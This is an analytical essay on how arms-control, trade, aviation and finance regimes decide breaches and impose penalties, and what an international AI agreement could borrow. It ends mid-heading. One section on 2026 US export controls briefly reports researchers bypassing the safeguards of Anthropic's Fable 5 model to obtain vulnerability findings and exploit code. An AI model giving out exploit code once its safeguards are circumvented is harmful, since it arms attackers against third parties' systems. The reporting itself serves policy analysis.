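The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rules make it easier to find facts than to impose consequences. A state that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members (31 of 41) vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. A decision of substance, such as a demand for correction, takes two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA Board needs only a majority of those voting. With 35 members and a quorum of 24, it could in theory find a breach with 13 votes.

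The treaty is vague about who decides that a breach has occurred. According to Trapp, some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, and others expected the Executive Council to decide. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power, since a body that needed consensus could easily fail to reach a decision. An AI treaty could avoid this uncertainty by specifying who decides.

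The OPCW dealt with many shortcomings through informal clarification, technical help and deadlines. Trapp judges that this worked well until combatants in Syria used sarin and chlorine. The members then split, and the split widened over whether the secretariat should investigate who was responsible. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let it do so. Russia and other opponents argued that the task belonged to the Security Council.

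Letting OPCW inspectors identify perpetrators divided the organisation, even though identification imposes no penalty. Supporters of separating inspection from judgement can take this as a warning against moving inspectors any closer to judgement. However, most members gave the inspectors this task because the Security Council had stopped doing it, after a Russian veto in 2017 ended the Council's joint investigation with the OPCW. Inspectors may therefore end up with the political body's work if that body fails to do it.

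#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate or board. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council, with all the evidence it can supply. The Council may then investigate. All parties have promised to cooperate, and the Council must tell them the results. The accuser has to rely on its own intelligence services, and the Council's permanent members can veto an investigation of themselves or their allies.

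The BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004) records that nobody had invoked Article VI in the almost three decades since the treaty entered into force. The treaty's worst known violator was the Soviet Union. Wasil and colleagues recount that its secret programme employed more than 50,000 people and came to light only when scientists defected. The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* reports that Russia invoked the article in October 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine and proposing a draft resolution to set up a commission of investigation. The Security Council did not adopt the draft.

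Governments tried to fill the gap with a protocol that had its own means of investigation, but the talks ended without agreement in August 2001. There is a substitute for cases of alleged use of such weapons. In 1982 the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate these allegations at the request of any member state, and the Security Council encouraged the practice in 1988. These investigations need no Council vote, but they do not cover secret production, which is the closer parallel to a forbidden training run.

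| Treaty | Who decides | Voting rule | Available remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Board of Governors (35 states) | Majority of those voting | Call for correction, report to the UN, loss of assistance, call for return of materials |
| IAEA Statute | General Conference (all members) | Two-thirds of those voting, after a recommendation by the Board | Suspension of membership rights |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Executive Council (41 states) | Two-thirds of all its members | Demand for correction, recommendation of measures, report to the UN |
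| Chemical Weapons Convention | Conference (all parties) | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting | Suspension of rights, recommended collective measures, report to the UN |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Security Council | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | Investigation, then any measure the Charter allows |

The case for referral rests most strongly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, because the IAEA and the OPCW can send the Security Council a file that inspectors have compiled and a board of many states has examined. Under the biological weapons treaty, a complaint reaches the Council as one government's accusation against another.

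### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with the IAEA has been popular for several years, but the people who make it do not all want the same thing.

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company could deploy a model. Restricting deployment would mean giving direct orders, and the IAEA has no general power to tell a country which reactors it may run. A few weeks later, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

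Stubb and Støre have been more cautious about what form the body should take. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer one like the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. But he wanted to leave the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre, who had also drawn the comparison with the IAEA, said in the interview that he would be glad to see the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 take up the subject, since both are more focused than the UN.

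If the G7 or G20 took the Security Council's place, a referral could lead only to joint action by willing governments. The G7's members could coordinate export controls, but they do not include China. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its decisions are not binding. An agency outside the UN could still get a case before the Council, because any UN member can bring a dispute there.

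*UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) proposes international inspection of AI companies but does not say what should happen after a bad result. Accascina points out that the UN has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work or evaluate a training run, and he cites the IAEA as proof that an international agency can work inside the facilities of a dangerous industry. Britain and the United States already test frontier models through voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He thinks the companies cooperate partly because they can cite a test as a credential. That incentive would be weaker if the testers could also impose fines, so his proposal fits the argument for separating inspection from punishment.

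Wasil and colleagues come closest to examining the enforcement procedure, and they do not recommend copying it. They consider robust verification essential but warn that relying on outside bodies can lead to political deadlock, as it did over Syria's chemical weapons. They leave open what an AI institution should be able to do by itself and how much it should rely on the Security Council or individual member states.

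MIRI's treaty draft of September 2025 takes more from existing procedures than most of these proposals. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the drafters based its dispute rules on three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Article XII. They cut the deadline for answering a clarification request from ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly, and thought even five might be too long.

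Inspection modelled on the IAEA's has many supporters, but few have asked for the IAEA Statute's duty to report every confirmed breach to the Security Council, and none of the proposals described here includes it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France, at the Council's session of 23 September, argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical matters available for harmful as well as peaceful use. If so, the Council might accept such cases, because a breach of an AI agreement could amount to the threat to the peace that Article 39 of the Charter requires. At the same meeting, however, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States can veto any resolution that would put the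 French argument into practice.

### Whether the nuclear model fits AI

Critics of the nuclear comparison first note that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that is easy to copy. Most AI developers are also private companies, whereas the IAEA deals with governments.

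Supporters can answer that inspectors would count chips and electricity instead of files. A large training run needs many specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide, so there is something to inspect before the model exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that an international agency can inspect private industry. Each party must set up a national authority and pass laws that bind its companies, and the OPCW visits commercial plants. This argument holds for large runs at declared sites. It is weaker if better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with far fewer chips, and it does not apply once the weights have spread.

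The more serious difference is who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the five permanent members of the Security Council to keep their nuclear weapons and requires full inspections only of the other parties. Nuclear referral was therefore designed for cases where the most powerful states judge weaker ones. In AI, the most important states to inspect would include the United States and China, which would also be among the judges.

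The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent than the IAEA because it binds the Security Council's permanent members on the same terms as everyone else. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under OPCW verification. The treaty's members can also put some pressure on a great power without the Security Council. In 2023, Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council after failing to win enough votes for re-election. But this was a mild rebuke, and it did not make Russia change course. The precedent shows that great powers will accept inspection, but it provides little evidence about whether an outside body could punish them.

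Defenders of referral argue that a vote to punish the United States or China would not give anyone the means to do it. If the state complied, persuasion would probably have been enough. If it refused, the remaining measures would be economic war or actual war between nuclear powers. In their view, the veto keeps the UN from ordering a conflict that it could not win or control. The drawback is that a referral against either country would probably produce only a published finding, and any further response would come from governments acting on their own.

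## The case for leaving penalties to states

If a referral against a powerful country would end with governments acting on their own, a treaty could leave penalties to them from the start. Governments already have the customs officers, courts and regulators that an agency lacks. They can also act without a vote in an international body, so nobody can veto their response.

Supporters of this position disagree about how large a role international oversight should have. Some want an international body to set standards, check whether countries meet them and publish the results, while each government decides how to respond when a country falls short. The US government wants no international oversight and would have each country regulate AI under its own laws.

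### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme that combines common standards with national penalties. Their International AI Organization would leave oversight of companies to national regulators, and its auditors would check whether a country had written the standards into law and could enforce them. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

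If a company trained a large model without a licence and its national regulator did nothing, the organisation would withdraw the country's certificate. The participating countries' trade laws would then trigger the import and chip bans.

Those countries may be reluctant to impose the trade bans, since each would lose trade and would prefer the others to do the punishing. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own certificate. Governments would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcement. But such an agreement would be harder to launch, and the departure of one or two large markets could lead others to leave in turn.

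Whether a ban on a country's AI exports outweighs the savings from lax regulation depends on how much of the market takes part. Suppose lax regulation saves the country's AI industry 5 billion dollars a year, and the industry earns 6 billion a year from exports. If participating countries buy half of those exports, a ban costs the industry 3 billion a year, which is less than lax regulation saves. They would have to buy more than five-sixths of the exports for the ban to outweigh the savings. Withholding chips would add to the loss, because it also limits what the industry can sell at home.

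Some general evidence supports attaching penalties to treaties. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which combined 224 studies and found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed likely to make treaties more effective. But the review covered many kinds of treaty and did not test trade bans on a technology like AI.

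The proposal also excludes AI systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, because Trager and colleagues expect slower progress on arms control. A country could therefore keep its certificate while its army trained a model that no company would be allowed to train.

### A compute cap that each party enforces

A draft treaty from the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), leaves even more to states. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations, for both civilian and military purposes, and require regulation of those above 10²¹. Under Article V, each party takes "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and reports the locations of its large concentrations of chips. Article IV requires each party to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for halting a dangerous training run.

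The draft contains no penalty for a government that fails to do this. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The draft includes some referral, since governments must report any person or group they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, but it does not specify what the Council should do. The parties also promise to negotiate over an international agency meant mainly to ensure effective enforcement, so national enforcement is partly a temporary arrangement.

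Both the compute cap and certification proposals have governments punish companies on their own territory. Certification also has them impose trade penalties on other governments that fail to control their companies. A country that protects a favoured company breaks both agreements, but only certification specifies a penalty for doing so.

### How aviation does it

Certification resembles how governments have handled airline safety for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It publishes the results but cannot ground an aircraft. Trager and colleagues explain that national regulators enforce the standards by restricting access to their own airports and airspace.

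The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards. If the country fails, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Mexico was in this position from May 2021 to September 2023. The European Union publishes a list of airlines it bans. In June 2025 it listed 169 airlines, 142 of them from 17 countries whose authorities the EU considered unable to supervise them properly.

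Another 22 of the listed airlines were Russian. The EU had begun adding them to the list in April 2022 because they were flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates. Russia could not use its Security Council veto to prevent this. The listing had little effect, though, because the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine.

Leaving the penalty to each regulator can produce very different responses to the same audit. ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand in June 2015. That December, the FAA downgraded the country, while the EU decided not to ban its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the American restriction on Thai airlines remained until the FAA restored Thailand's rating in April 2025, more than seven years later. An AI certificate could lead to similar disagreements unless the agreement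 also specified what each participant had to do and when it had to stop.

### How finance does it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It cannot fine countries, and its main tool is publishing lists. The "black list" covers the most serious cases, including Iran and North Korea, and the FATF can call on governments to take measures against the countries on it. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), countries on the milder list have serious deficiencies but have promised to correct them within agreed periods while the FATF monitors them more closely.

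The grey list does not require anyone to stop doing business with a country, but banks and investors may do less of it anyway. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries often have other problems that drive investors away, so they used a machine-learning method that selects, from many possible influences, those that help to predict either capital flows or listing, and then estimates the effect of listing with those influences held constant.

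That is a very large effect, and a later paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, found a smaller one. It combined a related machine-learning method with a comparison of flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. The papers use different data, so the gap does not show that either is wrong. By either estimate, a published judgement can cost a country a good deal of money even if no government votes for sanctions.

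Countries can also get off the list. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation*, a page from the Finnish financial supervisor, lists Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco as no longer under increased monitoring. In the same round of decisions, the FATF expressed significant concern about Vietnam's slow progress and said it would consider further steps if the country had not made tangible improvements by the next meeting.

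On its own, publishing a list would probably achieve less for AI than it does in finance. Banks avoid risky countries partly because their own regulators can fine them for handling criminal money. A business that uses a cheap and capable model from an uncertified country has no comparable reason to stop, unless the law where it operates gives it one. This is why the trade bans are so important to the proposal by Trager and colleagues.

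### The American case against any international oversight

The US government rejects the international part of these arrangements. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" of superintelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. President Trump now wants officials to use "superintelligence" for AI in general. Trump had attacked AI oversight as a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly the day before Kratsios spoke.

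Kratsios gave three main reasons. The first was sovereignty. He wanted each country to choose its own rules and build its own infrastructure. The second was democratic accountability. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he told other governments to do the same for their own people. The third was continued development, which he saw no reason to pause or constrain with new global structures. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator".

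He left room for government action and listed measures the United States had already taken, including testing new models with the companies, setting up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, and clarifying how existing law applies to harmful uses. Washington is also open to some international cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), and American officials were discussing with allies joint responses to certain security threats.

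The hardest of these arguments to answer is that an international secretariat is not accountable to voters. National rules also let countries learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a badly chosen global limit would apply everywhere at once. A government that regulates companies at home does not need to admit foreign inspectors who might pass on the companies' secrets, a risk that Trager and colleagues also take seriously.

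But accountability to American voters does not help people elsewhere if an American model harms them. Kenya's parliament can regulate the use of a model in Kenya, but it cannot order a laboratory in California to stop a training run. Without an international limit, there is also no international breach to penalise. If the US government considers the run lawful, other countries can only restrict what enters their markets or put pressure on that government.

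### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly a national government can take a model offline. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

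The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

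According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needed a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government had previously used similar letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

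The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that less capable public models could also find them. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, told Congress that no other government department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). An agency's inspectors would face the same kind of dispute over the danger, but a treaty could at least specify the standard of proof and let another body review the decision.

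The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules the letter cited concerned military-intelligence uses in particular countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from all countries. It also argues that a person who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has probably not received an export, since the model stays on the company's servers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

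The episode supports enforcement by governments rather than by an agency mainly because of speed: the models went offline within seven hours of the letter's arrival. The US government also acted against one of its own leading companies, so it does not always shield them. But the order restricted foreigners' access and did not forbid Anthropic to use the models at home or train a more powerful one. If the company had been able to identify its American users, it could have kept serving them.

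The order was also hard to reconcile with what Washington had been offering other countries. In February, Kratsios promised partner nations American-built infrastructure under their own control, saying "They build it; it's yours" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Four months later, customers around the world lost access to two American models in one evening, and their governments had no say in the shutdown or the restoration of access. A country could own its data centres and still lose access to a model that runs on Anthropic's servers.

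Export controls work less well once a model has left those servers. The R Street Institute argues that they can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips that officials can trace by serial number. Fable could disappear overnight because Anthropic controlled every copy, but no company has that control once a model's weights have spread. The same problem affects certification, because a customs officer can stop a shipment of chips but not a downloaded model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to develop further to deal with it.

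### Shielded companies and unequal states

A government has good reasons to protect a leading AI company. The company pays taxes, attracts investment and may give the country a military advantage. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. A regulator under such a government may be slow to conclude that the company has broken an international limit.

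The opposite danger is selective enforcement. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither case proves favouritism, but a foreign government cannot easily tell whether such decisions are based on the model's danger or the company's relations with the White House.

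Other countries can sometimes correct a lenient regulator. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The FAA, the US regulator, at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. China grounded it on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, and the FAA followed on 13 March. No international body had to vote, and the manufacturer was from the most powerful country. This is probably the best precedent for leaving penalties to states. The groundings worked because each country could remove most of the danger to its people by keeping the aircraft out of its own airspace. Refusing to buy a foreign AI model offers less protection if the danger is that the model escapes its developer's control or helps somebody attack computers abroad.

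In most cases, though, strong states penalise weak ones. Losing routes between Mexico and the United States matters much more to Mexican airlines than to American ones. The FATF's lists follow a similar pattern. In 2016, its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put Russia on either list.

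Countries' power to penalise each other would probably be more unequal in AI than in aviation. A small country that banned American models might deprive its businesses of the best tools, while the American companies would lose only a few customers. A group of countries would have more influence. The EU can already fine foreign AI providers that sell in its market, and making the most advanced chips depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the Netherlands has so far used its controls on chipmaking machines mostly in line with American policy against China. These governments could penalise a superpower, but doing so would cause them serious harm.

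### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect the strongest states to penalize one another through sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country close to dominating the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and would therefore hold back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat needs no treaty, agency or vote, and it could apply to the United States and China, which have little to fear from a trade ban by smaller countries.

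The weakness of this approach is that a state that misreads the evidence can do a lot of harm. Nuclear deterrence concerns an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a dangerous training run may look much like a permitted one. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it may damage a lawful project and start a military conflict. If sabotage only delays the project, the target can rebuild it in a better-protected place. Only states with the means to carry out the threat can make it, so weaker countries would again depend on the judgement of stronger ones.

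Sabotage is also hard to reconcile with international law, even as a countermeasure, particularly if the target never agreed to a limit. A treaty would specify which projects were forbidden, and inspectors could show that a suspected training run was harmless before anyone attacked it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want states to declare in advance what would provoke a response and to let one another see something of their AI projects. Even a system based on threats between governments would therefore be safer with some of the verification that Washington rejects.

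## The case for penalties that take effect unless states vote to stop them

Under most of the arrangements described so far, an accuser has to gather support for a penalty after the breach, and the accused state only has to keep enough governments from agreeing to it. With an automatic trigger, governments decide in advance what the penalty will be and what sets it off. The penalty then takes effect after a fixed time unless they vote to stop it, so the accused state has to gather the votes.

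Making sanctions the default can greatly increase the chance that they are imposed. Suppose each of the five permanent members of the Security Council independently has a 60% chance of siding with the accuser, and vetoes any resolution it disagrees with. An ordinary sanctions resolution can pass only if all five side with the accuser, so its chance of passing is at most 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If sanctions instead return automatically unless the Council votes to prevent it, they stay off only if all five side with the accused, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Sanctions would therefore return at least about 99% of the time. Real governments do not decide independently, but whenever the five are divided, a veto leaves the default in place.

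### Snapback under Resolution 2231

In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The United States could have kept the existing sanctions in force indefinitely by vetoing their repeal. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, argues that the difficulty of undoing resolutions can make Council members wary of passing them. Russia or China could also have vetoed the return of the sanctions once they were lifted. The deal avoided both vetoes through a mechanism called snapback. The Council lifted the sanctions, but each state in the deal could start a process that would bring them back.

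The full text of Resolution 2231 appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The process works as follows:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
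3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
4. The accuser can halt the process before the deadline by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue.

The Security Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto to pass, so a permanent member that wants the sanctions back can defeat it alone. An accuser without a veto needs seven of the fifteen members to withhold their support.

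The accusing state does not need a finding by the IAEA. It only has to believe that the other side has broken the nuclear deal. But the deal's own dispute procedure was supposed to come first and could take up to 35 days, so Galbraith puts the minimum time from the first complaint to the return of sanctions at 65 days.

Galbraith also lists earlier resolutions with triggers. In 1994, the Council suspended some sanctions on Yugoslavia for 100 days and let them return within five days if the Secretary-General made certain findings. That trigger depended on a neutral official, whereas Resolution 2231 let the accusers activate its trigger. No Council member questioned the legality of snapback when adopting Resolution 2231, but the members added that the deal's terms should set no precedent for other states.

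An AI treaty would also have no earlier sanctions to restore. The Security Council had already agreed on the Iran sanctions between 2006 and 2010, so the negotiators of the Iran deal only had to provide for their return. Governments have never agreed on sanctions for a forbidden training run, and would have to negotiate them from the beginning.

### How snapback worked in 2025

Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day period on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). They offered Iran more time if it resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming cooperation, which Russia considered real progress. France replied that Iran still would not clarify where about 450 kilograms of enriched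 uranium were. The deadline had produced some movement from Iran, but not enough to satisfy the Europeans.

On 19 September, the Council rejected a resolution to continue the relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and abstentions by Guyana and South Korea. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to extend the deal's deadlines by six months failed by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

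Both drafts fell short of the nine votes needed to pass, so they failed without a veto. Without the trigger, though, the sanctions would not have returned. Nine members wanted them back, which is just enough to pass an ordinary resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

Instead, the two countries denied that anything had happened. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian representative said on 26 September. Russia argued that Britain, France and Germany had broken the deal themselves and so had lost the right to invoke snapback. A United Nations transcript shows that Russia also argued, in a later Council debate, that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and left no sanctions behind. The three countries reply that a valid snapback permanently ended the sanctions relief, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).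 The resolution's wording supports them on the expiry date, because under paragraph 9 it does not expire if the sanctions have already returned. The wording does not settle whether a state that has broken the deal may still accuse another.

The United States had caused a similar dispute in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it claimed that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to start snapback. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and the United States was almost alone in treating the sanctions as restored. The resolution's text was the same in 2025, but different states used it and more governments accepted the result.

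Governments that accept the 2025 snapback apply the sanctions through their own laws. The European Union, for example, restored its measures on 29 September 2025. The UN itself has done little to enforce them. The old resolutions provide for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Security Council Report (2026) describes how the dispute over this committee prevented the Council from agreeing on chairs for any of its subsidiary bodies in 2026. In March, the United States, as Council president, took over the chair's functions and drafted a report. The committee adopts reports by consensus, and Russia and China objected.

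The Council did hold a debate that month. Russia and China tried to stop it, but no member has a veto in a procedural vote, and they lost 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that in September the committee still had neither a chair nor experts. Guterres had proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate that eleven members supported, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

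This affects what the sanctions can achieve. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, repeats an American claim that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored arms embargo. The panel's job would have been to investigate such claims. France has suggested that willing governments might monitor the sanctions themselves, as they did after a Russian veto ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024.

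### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used an automatic rule for much longer. Under the trade agreement that preceded it, expert panels ruled on disputes, but a ruling took effect only if every member agreed, including the loser. The European Community used this requirement to block two rulings against its restrictions on banana imports, in 1993 and 1994.

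Since 1995, World Trade Organization members have had to adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member agrees to reject it, a rule called reverse consensus. The members have never rejected a ruling, because the winner would have to vote against itself. The same rule applies when a country asks for a panel, when the appeal judges have ruled, and when the winner asks for permission to retaliate because the loser has not complied. When the banana dispute came back under the new rules, Europe could no longer block it, and in 1999 the United States received permission to retaliate against European trade worth $191.4 million a year.

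The WTO's trigger is stricter than snapback's. An independent panel must rule before any step becomes automatic, so the accusing state's belief that a violation occurred is not enough.

The WTO's founders required ordinary consensus, rather than reverse consensus, to appoint appeal judges, so any member country can block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and missing their deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven judges, who serve four-year terms, and it needs three to hear a case. In December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, and the body could no longer hear new appeals.

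However, a losing country can file an appeal, and the members cannot adopt the panel's ruling until the appeal is over. Because there are no judges to hear it, the appeal never ends, so in practice the loser can again veto the ruling. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel exports, and the United States did so the next month after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs. The EU, China and other members set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it covers only members that have joined, and the United States has not.

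### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention follow the same principle. Article IX lets them go ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members object in time. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of the other 39 members don't oppose it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, at least 30 of the council's 51 members would instead have to vote for an inspection.

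No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. The drawbacks of requesting one, rather than the voting rule, are the obstacle. The accusing state has to name a site, which may reveal what its intelligence services know and how they learned it. The accused state can then keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, possibly long enough to remove evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that the inspection cleared it. It can also demand an inspection in return, and the Executive Council may make an accuser that has abused the procedure pay some of the costs. A government can avoid these problems by raising its suspicions privately or asking the Executive Council to seek clarification. The first request will also look more hostile the longer states go without a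 challenge inspection.

Snapback has a similar history. France told the Security Council in September 2025 that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019, but the Europeans did not use the trigger until August 2025, less than two months before it expired. Under an automatic rule, the accuser doesn't need to gather votes, but someone still has to decide that an open accusation is worth the trouble.

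### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005 and wrote *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, proposed that the Security Council adopt a standing resolution under Chapter VII that named no country and applied to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. Triggering it would not depend on an individual accuser. The state would have to give inspectors wider access than its agreement with the agency required. If it had not cooperated fully after 60 days, it would have to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. If it still refused, other countries would have to stop military cooperation with it.

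The proposal has governments agree on penalties before anyone has broken the rules. At that point they do not know whether the first violator will be an ally or an enemy, so they can judge the penalty on its merits. During a crisis, their decision depends mostly on which country is accused. A state considering a breach would also know in advance what it would lose. The Security Council has made general rules about weapons before, in Resolution 1540, but it has not adopted this proposal.

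The proposal's weakest point is its reliance on a finding by the IAEA Board. The Board would have even more reason to delay a finding that triggered penalties automatically. Governments would lobby the Board as they now lobby the Security Council, but the accuser would have a better chance at the Board, where no member has a veto.

The permanent members might also hesitate because any one of them could veto the repeal of a standing resolution. A standing resolution on nuclear weapons would have posed little risk to them, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows them to keep theirs. But one on AI would apply to their own companies' training runs.

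### A pause set off by safety institutes

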